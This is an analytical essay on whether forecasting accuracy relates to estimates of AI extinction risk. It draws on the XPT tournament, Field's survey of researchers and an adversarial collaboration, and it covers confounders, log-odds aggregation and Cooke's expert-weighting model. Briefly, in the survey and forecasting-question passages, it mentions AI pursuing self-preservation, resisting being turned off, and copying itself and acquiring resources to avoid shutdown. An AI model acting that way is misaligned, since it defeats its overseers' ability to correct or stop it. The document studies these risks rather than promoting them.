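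### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful test would compare each participant's predictions for superforecasters and for domain experts. The median estimate of total extinction risk was about 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts, so a participant who understood the disagreement should have predicted a sixfold gap, while one who assumed that everyone shared their own view would have predicted the same number for both groups.

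Suppose Lena and Omar both put the risk of extinction at 30%. Lena predicts that superforecasters and experts will also say 30%, while Omar predicts 5% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Both are far too high about the experts, but only Omar correctly predicts that the experts' estimate is six times the superforecasters'. If projection raises a person's two predictions by the same factor, it doesn't change the ratio between them. Researchers could check whether people who predict this ratio well give lower extinction estimates. If they do, projection would be a much less likely explanation, and Clancy's argument would be stronger.

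Researchers could also compare people whose own estimates are equally far from the median in each direction. If the median is 1%, they could check whether people who said 0.1% predicted the median better than people who said 10%, measuring errors as ratios. If people only projected their own views onto others, the two groups would be equally inaccurate, whereas Clancy's argument suggests that the people with low estimates should do better.

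Researchers could also measure intersubjective accuracy on questions unrelated to disaster, such as the price of hydrogen. A high estimate of extinction risk doesn't directly affect someone's guess about what others think hydrogen will cost, although answering habits could still affect both. To check for carelessness, researchers could repeat each analysis without people who spent very little time or gave the same number for many questions. They could also use only predictions made before the groups saw each other's forecasts.

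### Why accuracy about events gave a different result

Risk estimates were linked to intersubjective accuracy but not to accuracy on resolved events, and these findings are compatible. People with typical views can predict a median well by assuming that others agree with them, but this assumption doesn't help them predict a benchmark score or the amount of carbon captured from the air. If such projection explains the quintile figures, a near-zero correlation between risk estimates and accuracy on resolved events is unsurprising.

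The two results are harder to reconcile if people who predict other forecasters well have a general insight that also helps them predict events. Suppose intersubjective accuracy has a correlation of −0.4 with the logarithm of extinction estimates and 0.5 with accuracy on events, and this insight explains both correlations. The expected correlation between accuracy on events and extinction estimates is then their product, −0.2, or stronger if intersubjective accuracy is a noisy measure of insight. The XPT had about a 74% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2.

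If the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy is only 0.2, the expected correlation falls to −0.08, which the XPT would have detected less than one time in five. The results would then be easy to reconcile, but predicting others well would also be a weaker reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has the outcomes and the participants' predictions of one another, so it can calculate the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy.

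## What could create or hide a link

Accuracy and extinction estimates could be correlated even if accurate forecasters had no special insight into extinction, and a real link could also fail to show up. The possible reasons are measurement noise, which forecasters take part, how closely they follow AI, how fast they expect it to advance, which group they belong to, how they use probabilities and which questions they answer. Some of these raise the correlation and others lower it, so a result near zero, like the XPT's, doesn't rule them out.

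### Who takes part and who stays

Organisers who recruit some people for their accuracy and others for their interest in AI risk can create a negative correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose there are 400 potential participants, half of them accurate and half of them worried about AI, with no relationship between the two traits. The organisers write to people with good forecasting records and also advertise in a newsletter whose readers tend to worry about AI. These people join:

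| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 56% |
| Inaccurate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% |

Among the 140 participants, the correlation between accuracy and worry is −0.24. People who were neither accurate nor worried had little reason to join, so most of the inaccurate participants are worried.

The XPT's recruitment partly resembled this example. Its superforecasters were selected for accuracy, and its experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% against 9%). The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be higher or lower. People who had attended a meetup also didn't necessarily join the tournament because of AI. Researchers could ask participants how they heard about a study and calculate the correlation separately for each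 route, which would remove most of the negative correlation in the example.

Recruiting only good forecasters has a different effect, which is to hide a link by leaving little variation in accuracy. If the true relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among participants is

observed r = kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Here r is the correlation in the wider population, and k is the standard deviation of accuracy among participants divided by the standard deviation in that population. If r is 0.30 and k is 0.5, the researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.16. The XPT probably had this problem to some degree, since the typical member of the public scored far below almost every participant. The same formula applies when the range of risk estimates is narrow, as in the AI Digest survey, where three-quarters of respondents put the risk above 10%.

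Recruiting people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk exaggerates any link between accuracy and risk estimates. If it doubles the standard deviation of the risk estimates, a correlation of 0.15 in the population becomes 0.29 in the study.

Dropouts can change the correlation in either direction. If inaccurate people who think AI is safe get bored and leave first, those who stay will show a negative correlation, as in the newsletter example. But if careless people who entered high numbers for everything leave first, the negative correlation they created disappears. The XPT's participants made their first forecasts alone, before most of the dropouts would have left, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the people who later quit had given unusual answers.

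### How closely people follow AI

People who follow AI closely may know how fast benchmark scores have been rising, and they may also have read more arguments that AI is dangerous. This could make them both more accurate on near-term questions and more worried about extinction. If following AI were the only thing connecting accuracy with extinction estimates, the correlation between the two would equal the correlation between following AI and accuracy multiplied by the correlation between following AI and extinction estimates.

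*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence on the link between following AI and worrying about it. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety concepts and four machine-learning concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

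One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.40 to −0.05, so the relationship could be substantial or very weak.

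Another concept was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field also found that some experts see AI as a tool people can control, while others see it as an agent that may resist control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about the safety concepts.

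If familiarity with these ideas had a correlation of 0.23 with extinction estimates and 0.30 with accuracy, it would produce a correlation of only 0.07 between accuracy and the estimates. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 1,600 people. But the 0.30 is assumed, because Field did not measure accuracy. Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, which is a poor substitute for asking them for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree with both statements.

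Following AI closely could even produce a negative correlation between forecasting accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. The most concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts it covered. If technical knowledge improves benchmark forecasts more than reading about AI safety does, the better forecasters might be less worried. However, these concepts included textbook topics such as logistic regression, which may not help anyone predict next year's benchmark scores.

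It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to show that the readings had any effect. The experiment was a weak test, since each text took less than five minutes to read.

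*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists and debated people who disagreed with them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Afterwards the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well, but their median estimate of the risk had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain most of their scepticism. But the organisers had chosen people who already gave low estimates and good reasons for them, so someone new to the subject might be easier to persuade.

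Researchers could measure the effect of following AI by giving forecasters one quiz on recent AI results and another on the arguments about risk, then comparing people with similar scores on both. If the more accurate forecasters still gave different extinction estimates than the less accurate ones, these two kinds of knowledge would not fully explain the difference.

### Expecting fast progress

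Bullishness, a general expectation that AI capabilities will advance quickly, can have a much larger effect. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with both accuracy and extinction estimates, it produces a correlation of 0.25 between them. If progress is disappointing and bullishness has a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy, it produces a correlation of −0.25 instead.

Both groups in the XPT underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so bullish participants probably had an advantage on those questions. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than people who expected it later, so bullishness would have produced little correlation between accuracy and extinction risk estimates that year.

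Researchers can adjust for bullishness by asking participants when they expect some distant AI milestone, and then using the standard formula for removing a third factor:

adjusted r = (r − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the observed correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates, a is the correlation between bullishness and accuracy, and b is the correlation between bullishness and extinction estimates. Suppose b is 0.5 and something other than bullishness adds 0.10 to r in every period.

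| AI progress | Bullishness and accuracy | Observed correlation | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than most people expected | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| About as expected | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Slower than most people expected | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

The observed correlation changes sign, while the adjusted one hardly changes. In practice the adjustment would work less well, because one question about a distant milestone is a noisy measure of bullishness. If the question's reliability were 0.5, and bullishness were the only link between accuracy and extinction estimates in a fast period, the adjusted correlation would be 0.14 instead of zero.

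A good argument against adjusting for bullishness is that it could discard the best evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone might have been bullish in 2022, and therefore accurate, because they understood that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. But someone who is always bullish about new technology would have made the same forecasts and received the same score.

A partial solution is to measure separately how well people predicted the average pace of progress and how well they predicted which benchmarks would improve most. Suppose two forecasters predict how many percentage points the best score on each of four benchmarks will rise in a year.

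| Benchmark | Actual rise | Rosa's forecast | Karim's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Rosa predicted the average pace of improvement exactly but had no idea which benchmarks would improve most. Karim's forecasts were 10 points too low on every benchmark, so he predicted the differences between benchmarks correctly. If a researcher removes each person's average error, Karim's forecasts become perfect and Rosa's are still off by 15 points on average. General optimism about AI progress can't explain a record like Karim's, so it would be an unlikely reason for any difference in extinction estimates among people with his kind of accuracy.

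Forecasting the average pace of AI progress is also a valuable skill, and it matters more for predicting when advanced AI will arrive than knowing which benchmarks will improve. Over several years, a forecaster with insight into the pace should lower their forecasts before progress slows down, while one who is always bullish won't.

Even if bullishness reflects real insight, it bears on only part of an extinction estimate, so it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without adjusting for bullishness. The unadjusted correlation shows whether accurate forecasters were more worried about extinction. Adjusting for bullishness shows whether they were more worried than less accurate forecasters who were equally bullish.

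### Combining two groups

A correlation can also appear when researchers combine two groups that differ in both accuracy and extinction estimates, even if accuracy and estimates are unrelated within each group. The invented data below are for five superforecasters (S) and five AI experts (E). Higher scores mean better accuracy.

```
Extinction
estimate
   10% |                E           E
    3% |                      E
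    1% | S           S  E           E
  0.3% |       S
  0.1% | S           S
       +------------------------------
         30    40    50    60    70
                Accuracy score
```

Among the superforecasters, the two least accurate people gave estimates of 0.1% and 1%, and so did the two most accurate. The experts' estimates follow the same pattern at higher values. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is therefore zero within each group, but it is about 0.61 across all ten people because the experts were more accurate and gave higher estimates. If the experts had been the less accurate group, the combined correlation would have been negative.

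This effect was probably small in the XPT. The median estimates of the 88 superforecasters and the 29 AI experts differed by a factor of eight. With that gap and the spread of estimates assumed earlier, the largest difference in accuracy between groups (0.18 standard deviations) would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 in either direction. Even if the AI experts were a full standard deviation more accurate than the superforecasters on AI questions, the correlation would be about 0.14.

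The effect could matter more in Field's survey. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This implies a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking that the risks are overstated. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, the group difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, which is nearly all of the −0.23 that Field reports. Academics who know the concept might then be no more worried than other academics.

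Researchers can remove a group effect by subtracting each group's average from its members' accuracy scores and extinction estimates before calculating the correlation. As with bullishness, this could remove a real link, since working on AI might make people both more accurate and more worried. But superforecasters and AI experts also differ in how the organisers recruited them, how they learned to forecast and whom they talk to. A comparison of two groups can't separate these explanations, however many people are in each. A link within both groups would be much more convincing.

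People also influence others in their own group. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how various developments by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. For both sceptics and worried participants, the most informative development was a change of mind by people they already tended to agree with. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the XPT's typical superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and lower it to 0.02% otherwise. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own, and raise it to about 32% otherwise. The median sceptic would keep the same estimate whether or not those researchers halved theirs.

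If people borrow their extinction estimates from colleagues but make their own benchmark forecasts, their individual accuracy will be only weakly related to their estimates, which would hide a link within each group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Participants in the XPT made their first forecasts alone. If accuracy was more strongly related to the extinction estimates in those forecasts than to the final ones, discussion probably hid part of the link.

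### Habits in giving probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that XPT participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Some of them may think civilisation is fragile. Others may give higher numbers to any unlikely event, which would affect their accuracy scores as well as their extinction estimates.

Giving higher probabilities to unlikely events can help or hurt accuracy, depending on how often those events happen. Ana, who gives unlikely events 2%, and Ben, who gives them 10%, would do equally well under log loss if about 5% of those events happened. Ana would score better if fewer happened, and Ben would score better if more did. Many of the XPT's resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which favours people like Ana and lowers the correlation between accuracy and extinction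 estimates. But most participants had considered the actual AI benchmark results unlikely, so those questions favour people like Ben and raise the correlation. The overall accuracy score combines both kinds of question, so the effects could partly cancel.

The XPT participants most convinced of AI risk were unusually extreme only in their long-range forecasts. A general forecasting habit therefore can't fully explain high AI estimates, because it should affect forecasts for next year as much as forecasts for 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. If so, someone could be careful about questions that researchers will soon score and much less careful about extinction, and their accuracy on near-term AI questions would be a poor guide to the quality of their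 extinction estimate.

Some people tend to give high or low probabilities for any danger. Researchers can reduce the effect of this habit by comparing each person's AI estimate with the same person's estimates for other dangers. Suppose Ines gives 3% for AI extinction and 0.3% for nuclear extinction, while Paul gives 30% and 3%. Both think AI is ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so by this ratio they are equally concerned about AI specifically. If accuracy is related to people's AI estimates but not to this ratio, the relationship isn't specific to AI. But the ratio also discards some real beliefs. Paul may have good reasons to think humanity is vulnerable to any large shock, or he may expect AI to make nuclear war more likely.

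Careless answers could also produce a negative correlation between accuracy and risk estimates, because they tend to be inaccurate and too high for tiny risks. Researchers can find some of them by looking for contradictions, such as a higher probability that something will happen by 2030 than by 2050.

Conscientious people might also worry more or less than others. In its summary of the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. If conscientious people are also better forecasters, accurate forecasters would tend to give lower estimates. But only 22 people took part, and the institute presents this as an idea for future research. Researchers could test it with a personality questionnaire and a record of the time each person spent.

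Some participants may have relied on other people's numbers instead of their own judgement. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters both stayed close to a published figure, their estimates would be similar even if their private beliefs differed, which would hide a link. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% suggests that most of them didn't stay close to a published figure. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign people to see different published estimates and compare their answers.

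### Questions on which the two sides agree

If worried and unworried people make the same near-term forecasts, comparing their accuracy won't reveal a link, however careful they are. The 2023 project is the best evidence on how often this happens, because its participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that divided them. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute.

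The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Several of them had strong public forecasting records. All 22 estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

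Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for near-term questions, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table shows some of the median forecasts and how strongly each answer would favour one side's forecast over the other's.

| Question about developments by 2030 | Worried side | Sceptics | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | 1.1 to 1 for sceptics | 1.2 to 1 for worried side |
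| Supporters of one US party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% | No difference | No difference |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for worried side | 4.5 to 1 for sceptics |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for worried side | 1.3 to 1 for sceptics |

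The two sides agreed about some near-term developments and disagreed strongly about others. Their medians on the coding question were almost the same, so the answer will do little to show which side forecasts better. The answer to the question about US testing rules will be much more informative, but the median participant on each side said it wouldn't change their estimate of existential risk at all. If the worried side turned out to be right about testing rules, its members would get better accuracy scores for understanding US politics, and the resulting correlation would be very weak evidence about extinction risk.

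The evaluation question is more relevant to extinction risk. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found those abilities, because many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. It was also the question most likely to bring the two sides together, although its answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that any single near-term question explains roughly 5–10% of the disagreement.

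Near-term expectations could still matter, because the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might have a much larger effect than any one of them. There is also a mathematical limit on how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one.

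Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried side. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median for the worried side was 2045. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction, the estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried side. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't directly show which side is right about the centuries after that.

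Questions on which the sides agree weaken any correlation that comes from different expectations about AI, as questions on other subjects can. For example, the correlation might be 0.30 on the questions that divide people and zero on the rest. If the dividing questions account for a fifth of the variation in the overall score, the overall correlation is only about 0.13.

A link can still appear when the two sides' median forecasts agree. Suppose both sides' median forecast for a benchmark is 70% and the result is 70%. If the sceptics' forecasts range from 65% to 75% and the worried side's range from 40% to 95%, the sceptics are more accurate on average, although neither side was more bullish. Questions like this are useful for measuring forecasting skill, because a general expectation of fast or slow progress gives neither side an advantage.

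Researchers could therefore score accuracy separately on questions where worried and unworried people agree and on questions where they differ. If accuracy is linked to risk estimates only on the questions that divide them, the link could exist because one side's outlook happened to match events. If the link appears on both kinds of question, a difference in skill is more likely. The 2023 project is too small for this analysis, and because it recruited people from the extremes, it would exaggerate any correlation. The XPT and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel have more people and a wider range of opinions, and either could supply the forecasts needed once enough questions resolve.

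## Weighting individuals instead of groups

Giving accurate forecasters more weight changes a combined extinction estimate only if their estimates differ from everyone else's. In the XPT, this weighting would probably change the combined estimate less than switching from a median to a mean would.

### Weights for the two groups

The superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 1.7%, but it depends almost entirely on the larger number. If the superforecasters' median had been 0.0038%, the mean would still be 1.5%.

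Averaging log odds avoids this problem. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is −5.57 for 0.38% and −3.48 for 3%. Their average, −4.52, converts back to 1.1%. An ordinary average still makes sense if exactly one group is right and nobody knows which, because the probability of extinction is then halfway between the two estimates. Log odds are a better choice if both estimates are rough measurements of the same risk and either could be several times too high or too low.

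The experts forecast AI progress better, so they arguably deserve more weight. On the four AI questions with published results, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. Weighting the groups in those proportions gives

combined log odds = (9.7 × −5.57 + 24.6 × −3.48) ÷ (9.7 + 24.6) = −4.07

or 1.7%. Other weights give different answers, but all of them are between 0.38% and 3%:

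| Weights | Superforecasters' share | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally (88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts) | 75% | 0.64% |
| Each group counts equally | 50% | 1.1% |
| Average probability given to the AI outcomes | 28% | 1.7% |
| 4 to 1 for the experts | 20% | 2.0% |
| 65 to 1 for the experts | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The last two rows use the strength of the evidence from the same four questions, which is 65 to 1 if the questions are independent and about 4 to 1 if they largely share causes. Weights based on the average probability reward people who exaggerate. All three sets of weights ignore the climate technology questions, on which the superforecasters' forecasts were closer.

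Group weights also give everyone in a group the same influence. When the two groups count equally, each AI expert has three times the influence of each superforecaster, and weighting experts over superforecasters by 24.6 to 9.7 raises that to nearly eight times. A superforecaster who predicted the benchmark results well would then count for about an eighth as much as an expert who predicted them badly. If accuracy is the reason for weighting, each person's weight should depend on their own record.

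### How individual weights change an average

A short derivation shows how much individual weights can matter. Let x be a person's log odds of extinction and w be that person's weight. The weighted mean is the sum of wx divided by the sum of w, which is the same as

weighted mean = mean(wx) ÷ mean(w)

The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

Cov(w, x) = mean(wx) − mean(w) × mean(x)

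Solving this for mean(wx) and substituting it into the first formula gives

weighted mean − plain mean = Cov(w, x) ÷ mean(w)

Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so

change in log odds = r × (SD of weights ÷ mean weight) × SD of estimates

Here r is the correlation between people's weights and their log odds. The middle term is the relative spread of the weights. It is 0.5 if half the people count three times as much as the other half, and 1 if the researcher discards half the people and counts the rest equally. If any of the three terms is zero, weighting makes no difference.

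Four invented forecasters illustrate the calculation:

| Forecaster | Extinction estimate | Log odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | −9.21 | 1 |
| B | 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | −4.60 | 1.5 |
| D | 10% | −2.20 | 1 |

The unweighted mean of the log odds is −5.73, which corresponds to a probability of 0.32%. Weighting raises this mean by 0.29, the product of the correlation between weights and log odds (0.31), the relative spread of the weights (0.35) and the standard deviation of the log odds (2.61). That increase multiplies the odds by about 1.3, so the weighted estimate is 0.43%.

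### The spread of the XPT's estimates

The effect of weighting participants on the XPT's result depends on how much they disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses 163 participants' estimates of AI extinction by 2100, including those of experts in other fields. Its averages exclude the seven participants, six of them superforecasters, who estimated exactly zero. The paper expresses the other 156 estimates as annual risks. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, these correspond to a 5th percentile of about 0.0001%, a median of 1.0% and a 95th percentile of 37%. The lowest estimate above zero was about one in 100 billion, and the highest was 92%.

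In log odds, the 5th and 95th percentiles are −13.9 and −0.5. These percentiles would be 3.29 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is about 4.1. This is approximate because the estimates are far from symmetrical. The 95th percentile is 37 times the median, while the 5th is about a ten-thousandth of it.

The next table uses a standard deviation of 4.06 and starts from the average log odds of the 156 estimates, which corresponds to about 0.43%.

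| Correlation between weights and estimates | Relative spread of weights | Odds multiplied by | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.53% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.64% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.4% |

A negative correlation of the same size would divide the odds by these numbers instead. If the lower half of the distribution were as narrow as the upper half, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 and the largest multiplier would fall from 3.4 to 2.1.

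The formula describes the people whose estimates a researcher is combining, so statistical significance is irrelevant. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between overall accuracy and risk estimates. If the correlation with log odds were 0.05, weights with a relative spread of 0.5 would raise the XPT's combined odds by only 11%. Weighting by accuracy on AI questions alone could have a larger effect.

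Because estimates vary so widely, even a weak correlation between accuracy and log odds can mean a large difference in estimates. The factor of ten assumed earlier corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3. With a standard deviation of 4.06, a correlation of 0.20 would make the most accurate quartile's typical estimate nearly eight times the least accurate quartile's. The XPT had about a 74% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, so its null result is weaker evidence against an eightfold difference than it would be with the narrower spread.

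Weighting accurate forecasters more heavily makes the combined estimate less stable. If accuracy is normally distributed, the most accurate tenth of the 156 people are on average 1.75 standard deviations more accurate than the typical participant. With a correlation of 0.1 between accuracy and log odds, their average estimate would have about twice the odds of the full group's. But the average of 16 estimates that vary this much has a 95% margin of error of about a factor of seven in either direction, compared with a factor of 1.9 for all 156, so keeping only the top tenth would add much more noise than correction.

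### The choice of average and the treatment of zeros

The choice of average can change the result much more than these weights do. The next table shows the same estimates combined in several ways, with each person weighted equally.

| Method | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Average log odds, with zeros changed to one in 100 billion | 0.18% |
| Average log odds, with zeros changed to 0.0001% | 0.30% |
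| Average log odds, without zeros | 0.43% |
| Median, without zeros | 1.0% |
| Ordinary mean, without zeros | Up to 9% |

The figure for the ordinary mean is an upper limit because it comes from compounding the average annual risk, which gives a higher number than averaging everyone's total risk. The ordinary mean of the annual risks is about 22 times the average based on log odds (the geometric mean of the odds). By comparison, the strongest weights in the earlier table multiplied the odds by 3.4.

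The ordinary mean is high because of a few very worried people. The participant who said 92% adds 0.59 percentage points to it, which is more than the entire estimate from averaging log odds. Averaging log odds gives a lot of influence to people with extremely low estimates. Leaving out the participant who said one in 100 billion would raise the combined odds by 14%, although there is no practical difference between that estimate and one in a billion.

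An estimate of zero has log odds of minus infinity, so a single zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the other estimates are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calls zeros unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and assumes that the people who gave them meant an astronomically low risk. Leaving zeros out therefore removes some of the least worried participants and raises the combined estimate. Replacing zeros with a tiny number keeps these participants in, but the result depends on the number chosen. The combined estimate is 0.30% with one replacement and 0.18% with the other.

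The median avoids most of this. Adding seven estimates of zero moves it down by only three or four places in the ranking, and it doesn't matter whether the lowest answer is one in a billion or zero. Researchers can weight a median too, by listing the estimates in order and stopping where half the total weight has been counted. Among the four invented forecasters, this gives C's estimate of 1%. The covariance formula doesn't apply to medians, but weights still matter only if the people who receive more weight tend to be higher or lower in the ranking.

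### Cooke's classical model

For decades, researchers in engineering and public health have weighted individual experts by their performance. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

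Experts answer two sets of questions. One set is about the quantities the analyst wants to know. The other set, called calibration or seed questions, covers the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how the model turns the seed questions into weights. An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose ranges were honest and correct would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value on three of ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss that many about 7% of the time. Missing seven of ten would happen about 0.0009% of the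 time. (The real calculation also checks whether the medians are too high or too low.)

The model weights each expert in proportion to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their informativeness, which measures how narrow their ranges are. It usually also gives zero weight to experts below a minimum statistical accuracy, chosen to produce the best combined score on the seed questions. Weights can therefore be extremely unequal. If the two experts in the example gave equally narrow ranges, one would count nearly 8,000 times as much as the other even without a minimum. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

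In 44 of 45 early studies of Cooke's method, performance weights scored better than equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge them. It says the result may therefore be biased towards Cooke's method and does not show how the weights would work on new questions.

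A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Early tests left out one question at a time and gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question is an unfair test of performance weights, using the example of a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert says heads has an 80% chance and the other says 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse with a missing head, so the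 weights always favour the expert who is worse at predicting the omitted toss. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the example also shows a weakness of the weights, since a single toss can change their ratio fourfold.

Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and repeated the test for every way of choosing that 80%. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a chance of less than one in five million.

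Most of this advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance-weighted forecasts had lower average statistical accuracy than equally weighted ones (0.43 versus 0.54) but were much more informative. An extinction estimate is a single probability with no range to narrow, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the methods on best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best performance-weighted method and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Combining full ranges with equal weights therefore gave errors only about 1.13 times as large as performance weighting. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers.

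The specific weights can still be unreliable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there were 560 possible sets of 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them had no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues say the results validate performance weighting (PW) as a method, "but not a specific PW combination".

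They also tested whether experts differ in accuracy by more than chance. For each question, they randomly shuffled the answers among the members of a panel, creating 1,000 shuffled panels with no lasting differences between people. The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of 49 studies, while chance alone would produce two or three. Experts therefore differ, at least on questions about one field that they answer at about the same time.

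Another problem with using the model for AI extinction is that it treats seed questions as independent, but AI benchmark results share causes. If someone's 90% ranges missed on all five benchmarks in a survey, the model would give a well-calibrated person a one-in-100,000 chance of this result. If the benchmarks all moved together, the chance would be one in ten.

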